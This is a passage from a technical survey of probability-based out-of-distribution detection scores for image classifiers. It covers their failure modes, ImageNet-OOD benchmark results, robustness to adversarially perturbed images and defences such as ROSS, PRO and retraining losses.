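Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a related pattern on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. MSP and GEN were among the best scores for detecting misclassified images of known classes, but other kinds of score did better when the images differed more from the training data. They also tuned for separating correct predictions from mistakes, which may have contributed to GEN's result.

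Images that show known classes in new ways pose a similar problem. In one version of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes as ID, and all the methods they tested had considerable difficulty.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person reviews them, a score that also catches the classifier's mistakes may be more useful than one that detects only new classes. But if the system collects them to discover new classes, every misclassified image of a known class, such as a dog or truck, is a false alarm.

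## When do probability-based scores fail, and what can be done about it?

Probability-based scores fail when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input or unsure about a familiar one. An attacker can cause either error by altering the image. Changing the score's parameters, γ and M, cannot help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs get the same probabilities. Scoring several noisy copies of an image gives some protection against attacks. Retraining can make the probabilities more informative, but it requires control of the classifier.

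### Confident predictions far from the training data

Probability-based scores rely on the expectation that a classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks instead make highly confident predictions on inputs far enough from the training data. These networks, which include ResNets, use the ReLU function between layers to replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

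Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network built with it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits follow a fixed linear formula, z = Vx + a. Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger factor α moves it along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region after leaving it, so beyond some α the scaled inputs all stay in one region. The logits there are αVx + a, and the gap between any two of them eventually grows in proportion to α, so the top probability approaches 1.

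Suppose three logits grow as 0.3α, 0.1α and 0. The top probability is 0.391 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 50. With a temperature of 5, the top probability still reaches 0.99995, but at α = 250. The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

As the probabilities approach a one-hot vector, GEN's sum approaches zero for every γ, so the input's score approaches the most ID-like value possible. MaxLogit and energy also fail in this example, because the top logit rises without limit.

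Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem, which requires scaling an input without limit, does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested random noise images on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They had to multiply the noise by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence, which usually took it outside the valid pixel range. After they clipped the values to that range, 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

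Ordinary OOD photographs are less extreme. The same network's top probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Confidence is lower on average for the OOD images, as MSP requires, but their scores overlap with the CIFAR-10 scores enough to limit MSP's AUROC to about 85% on both OOD sets. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

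### When two inputs get the same probabilities

Two inputs with the same p always get the same probability-only score. It is possible to work out how much this costs. Suppose a fraction s of OOD inputs have probability vectors that follow the same distribution as those of ID inputs. In pairs that include one of these OOD inputs, every score performs at chance. Even a score that ranks all other pairs correctly has an AUROC of at most

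1 − s/2

If a share s of OOD inputs has softmax probabilities distributed like those of ID inputs, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of these OOD inputs, so FPR95 is at least 0.95s. If s is 30%, the best possible AUROC is 85% and the best possible FPR95 is 28.5%.

GEN can perform poorly even when the softmax probabilities contain enough information to better separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. On BiT, for example, KL Matching also uses these probabilities but has a much lower FPR95. When the two kinds of input produce the same probability vectors, only information from outside those vectors can help distinguish them.

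The features sometimes contain that information. A ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits. But the features of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this with a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these three with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the features, had an AUROC of just 53.7% on the dogs.

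The paper also estimates how well a feature-based detector could do if it knew the OOD data in advance. For each OOD set, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out images. With the largest network, a ViT-G/14 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below 100% on a difficult set. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images. Still, the experiment suggests that better scores alone will not remove all the errors.

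### Uncertainty about the label

A familiar image can also get spread-out probabilities. A photograph of a laptop on a desk shows objects from two known classes, and a good classifier may divide its probability between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* calls this "label uncertainty" and argues that using logit-based and probability-based scores wrongly conflates it with novelty.

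To test this, the researchers selected ImageNet images to which human annotators had given several labels. A detector should accept these images because they come from the training distribution. The scores they tested, including MSP and Shannon entropy, distinguished these images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. They did not test GEN, which might do better because it is less sensitive to a split between a few top classes.

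The paper's evidence for the opposite error, confidence about new classes, is mixed. On the "striped" images from Textures, all the logit-based scores performed close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks, their average FPR95 was above 60%. With BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the FPR95 was above 95% on the SNLI dataset. This result is weak evidence of a failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. By the definition used here, its sentences show a covariate shift, so a confident answer may be correct.

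Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, asked whether newer detectors recognise new classes better than MSP when little else about the images changes. They drew their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K also comes, so that the two sets would have a similar photographic style. They removed every class above or below a known class in ImageNet's tree of concepts, then spent 26 hours selecting classes and checking images by hand. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

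The table gives the average AUROC for six of the nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the detector has to flag both images from the new classes and ImageNet images that the network misclassifies.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD and misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
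| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector, Max-Cosine, leads MSP by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the newer detectors' advantage on older test sets comes from differences in how the images look. Their test using drawings of known classes as the ID data supports this explanation. Every detector did worse than chance against ImageNet-OOD, which means it usually scored a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one. MSP's AUROC was 46.4%, compared with 39.9% for energy and 31.8% for ViM.

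These results do not show how much GEN improves on MSP for new classes, because Yang and colleagues did not test GEN or Shannon entropy. GEN's lead of 1.8 points on NINCO, another hand-checked dataset, suggests a small gain. ImageNet-OOD also leaves out all living things, because ImageNet's categories for them overlap in ways its tree of concepts does not record. It therefore provides little evidence about how well the scores detect unknown breeds or species, which can be especially similar to known classes.

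### One score for mistakes and new classes

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty matters less if the system only has to decide when to withhold an answer. An image of a new class and a misclassified image of a known class would both get a wrong label, so the system should withhold its answer in both cases. The last column of the table shows results for this task, where MSP is the best of the nine detectors. MSP also came first when Yang and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted photographs, artworks or sketches.

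The comparison also explains why MaxLogit can be better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at avoiding wrong answers. The two scores give images of new classes almost the same ranks. MaxLogit's small advantage on ImageNet-OOD comes from ranking *misclassified* ImageNet images higher, which helps it accept images of known classes but also makes it accept more wrong answers.

This is a good reason to use a probability-based score for abstention, but withholding the answer is still needless if both "laptop" and "desk" would be acceptable. The score also does not help when the classifier confidently labels a new object as a known one.

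### Images that someone has altered on purpose

Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can greatly alter a classifier's probabilities. Someone might use such changes to make a system accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured how well detectors withstand both kinds of attack. They changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

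The table gives AUROCs, averaged over six OOD sets, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the changes make OOD images look more familiar. PRO and ROSS are defences. The results on unaltered images for MSP, energy, GEN and PRO come from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmark.

| Score | Unaltered | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
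|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| GEN | 90.3 | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| GEN with PRO | 91.8 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 10.5 |
| MSP with ROSS | 84.2 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| GEN with ROSS | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |

At eight steps, an altered OOD image scores above a random familiar image more than 96% of the time with MSP, energy or GEN. This test did not include Shannon entropy, which would probably fail in the same way because a nearly one-hot vector also has low entropy. When the changes instead made familiar images look unfamiliar, the undefended scores did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 27.9% for MSP and 26.0% for GEN at eight steps.

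These figures are for a severe case, in which the person altering the images has full access to the network. Someone who can only submit images and read the probabilities would find it harder, so the figures may overstate the danger for a black-box service.

### Scoring noisy copies

ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues propose, makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and computes the chosen score for every copy. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation d, which measures how much they typically differ from m. The final score is

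min(S95, m) + max(0, m − S95)·(1 + λ/d)

S95 is set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a median score at or above it, and λ is 0.05 by default. The idea is that scores for familiar images change less under noise, so an image with a high median and a small d gets a bonus.

The bonus applies only to images whose median is above S95, so a threshold of S95 accepts the same images with or without it. All the protection at that threshold comes from the median. Stoica and colleagues still report that the bonus lowered FPR95 on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests from 53.8% to 45.8%. This is probably because they followed OpenOOD's protocol, which treats OOD images as positive and so uses a different threshold.

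ROSS needs neither gradients nor features, so it works with an interface that returns only probabilities. However, it requires 25 classifications per image. On a GPU that processed the copies together, this raised the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, but a user of a paid service might have to pay for all 25 requests. Reducing the number of classifications to five made little difference to the AUROC.

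A more serious drawback is that ROSS worsens detection on unaltered images. It lowers GEN's average AUROC from 90.3% to 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.2% to 69.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the drop is only about 0.4 points, but Stoica and colleagues did not test altered ImageNet images, so the benefit on those is unknown.

Less noise gives a better compromise on CIFAR-10. With half the default noise, ROSS with GEN has an AUROC of 89.6% on unaltered images, 79.3% at two steps and 66.7% at four. Even the default noise gives little protection against larger changes. At eight steps, it raises GEN's AUROC to only 54.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 43.9% on CIFAR-100.

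These figures may also overstate the protection, because the researchers chose the changes to fool the underlying score, not ROSS itself. In their one check with changes aimed at ROSS, on CIFAR-10 at four steps, the changes were slightly less effective.

### Using gradients to test how stable a score is

Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO) also examines how the score changes when an image is altered slightly. Chen and colleagues observed that small changes lower the classifier's confidence more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. PRO therefore uses gradients to make a few small changes that should lower the score, and keeps the lowest score it finds. Because PRO needs gradients, a score that uses it no longer relies on probabilities alone.

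Chen and colleagues designed PRO to improve detection on ordinary images and did not test it on deliberately altered ones. The table gives the AUROC without PRO, then with it. The CIFAR rows are averages over six OOD sets.

| Network | MSP | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 89.83 / 90.06 | not given / 91.11 | 90.30 / 91.79 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to corrupted images | 91.63 / 91.62 | not given / 92.95 | 92.14 / 95.00 |
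| CIFAR-100, standard | 78.60 / 79.10 | 79.70 / 80.04 | 80.23 / 80.32 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.02 / 76.90 | 77.38 / 77.66 | 76.85 / 76.62 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.23 / 85.54 | 88.01 / 87.85 | 89.76 / 89.32 |

PRO improves GEN by 1.5 points on the standard CIFAR-10 network and by 2.9 on the robust one. The larger gain is unusual, since PRO added less than half a point on three other robust CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, PRO makes GEN slightly worse. Chen and colleagues explain that small changes affect the scores of familiar images more when there are many classes, which shrinks the difference that PRO relies on.

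On altered CIFAR-10 images, PRO protected GEN about as well as ROSS did when the changes made familiar images look unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 56.0% at eight steps. PRO was much weaker than ROSS when the changes made unfamiliar images look familiar, which is the more dangerous error if the detector is meant to stop wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, PRO gave GEN almost no protection against either kind of change.

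The results without PRO also help separate GEN's contribution from that of entropy in general. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, switching from MSP to Shannon entropy raises the far-OOD AUROC by 2.8 points, while switching to GEN raises it by 4.5. But on near-OOD images, entropy is half a point better than GEN. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on three ResNet-50s trained with other augmentation methods, where entropy led by 0.1 to 0.6 points on near-OOD images and GEN led by 0.7 to 1.6 on far-OOD ones.

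### Retraining the classifier

Another approach is to train the classifier so that its probabilities better indicate whether an input is novel. This gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

An early example is IsoMax, a loss that Macêdo and colleagues developed in 2019 and 2020 for use with Shannon entropy. The network learns a reference point for each class, and each class's logit is the negative distance from the image's features to that class's point. The loss multiplies these logits by a constant, typically 10, only during training.

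Suppose an image's features are 0.5 closer to one of ten reference points than to the other nine, which are equally far away. During training, these distances give the correct class a probability of 0.943, so the loss is already small. After training, the same distances give a probability of only 0.155, and the entropy rises from 0.34 to 2.29 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Familiar images therefore no longer have nearly one-hot probabilities, so entropy can vary more with differences in distance. Macêdo and colleagues reported much better detection than with ordinary training and similar accuracy.

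GenCE, the more recent loss from Zhan and colleagues, keeps the usual softmax layer but compares each image with the others in its training batch. For image i with correct class y, the loss is

−log [p_y(x_i) / sum_j p_y(x_j)]

where the sum covers every image in the batch. Doubling the probability of "dog" for all the images leaves the loss for a dog image unchanged. The network can reduce the loss only by giving "dog" a higher probability on dog images than on the rest, so the loss does not reward indiscriminate confidence.

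On CIFAR-10 networks with SVHN as the far-OOD set, GenCE beat cross-entropy by 6.5 points and gave more consistent results. Across five training runs, the standard deviation of Shannon entropy's AUROC was 1.3 points with GenCE and 3.4 with cross-entropy. According to Zhan and colleagues, some of the cross-entropy runs produced networks that were highly confident about the SVHN digits. A standard deviation of 3.4 points is larger than many of the differences between scores, so comparing scores on a single trained network can easily mislead.

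This spread is much too small to explain GenCE's advantage over cross-entropy, but it could explain the advantage over the Brier loss, which was only about one point behind, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On near-OOD images, GenCE improved on cross-entropy by just one point.

Training on unfamiliar inputs can likewise help with easy OOD images but not with difficult ones. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give nearly uniform probabilities for noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this increased MSP's AUROC from 82.7% to 100% on noise and from 85.0% to 98.1% on SVHN, without reducing accuracy. But it slightly lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100, from 85.6% to 85.2%, and on photographs of classrooms, from 87.2% to 85.8%.

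Using real photographs as training outliers can help more, but the choice of photographs matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a test in which a network learned "keyboard", "porcupine" and an extra class for everything else, trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a varied set of outliers improved detection on most OOD sets but reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.
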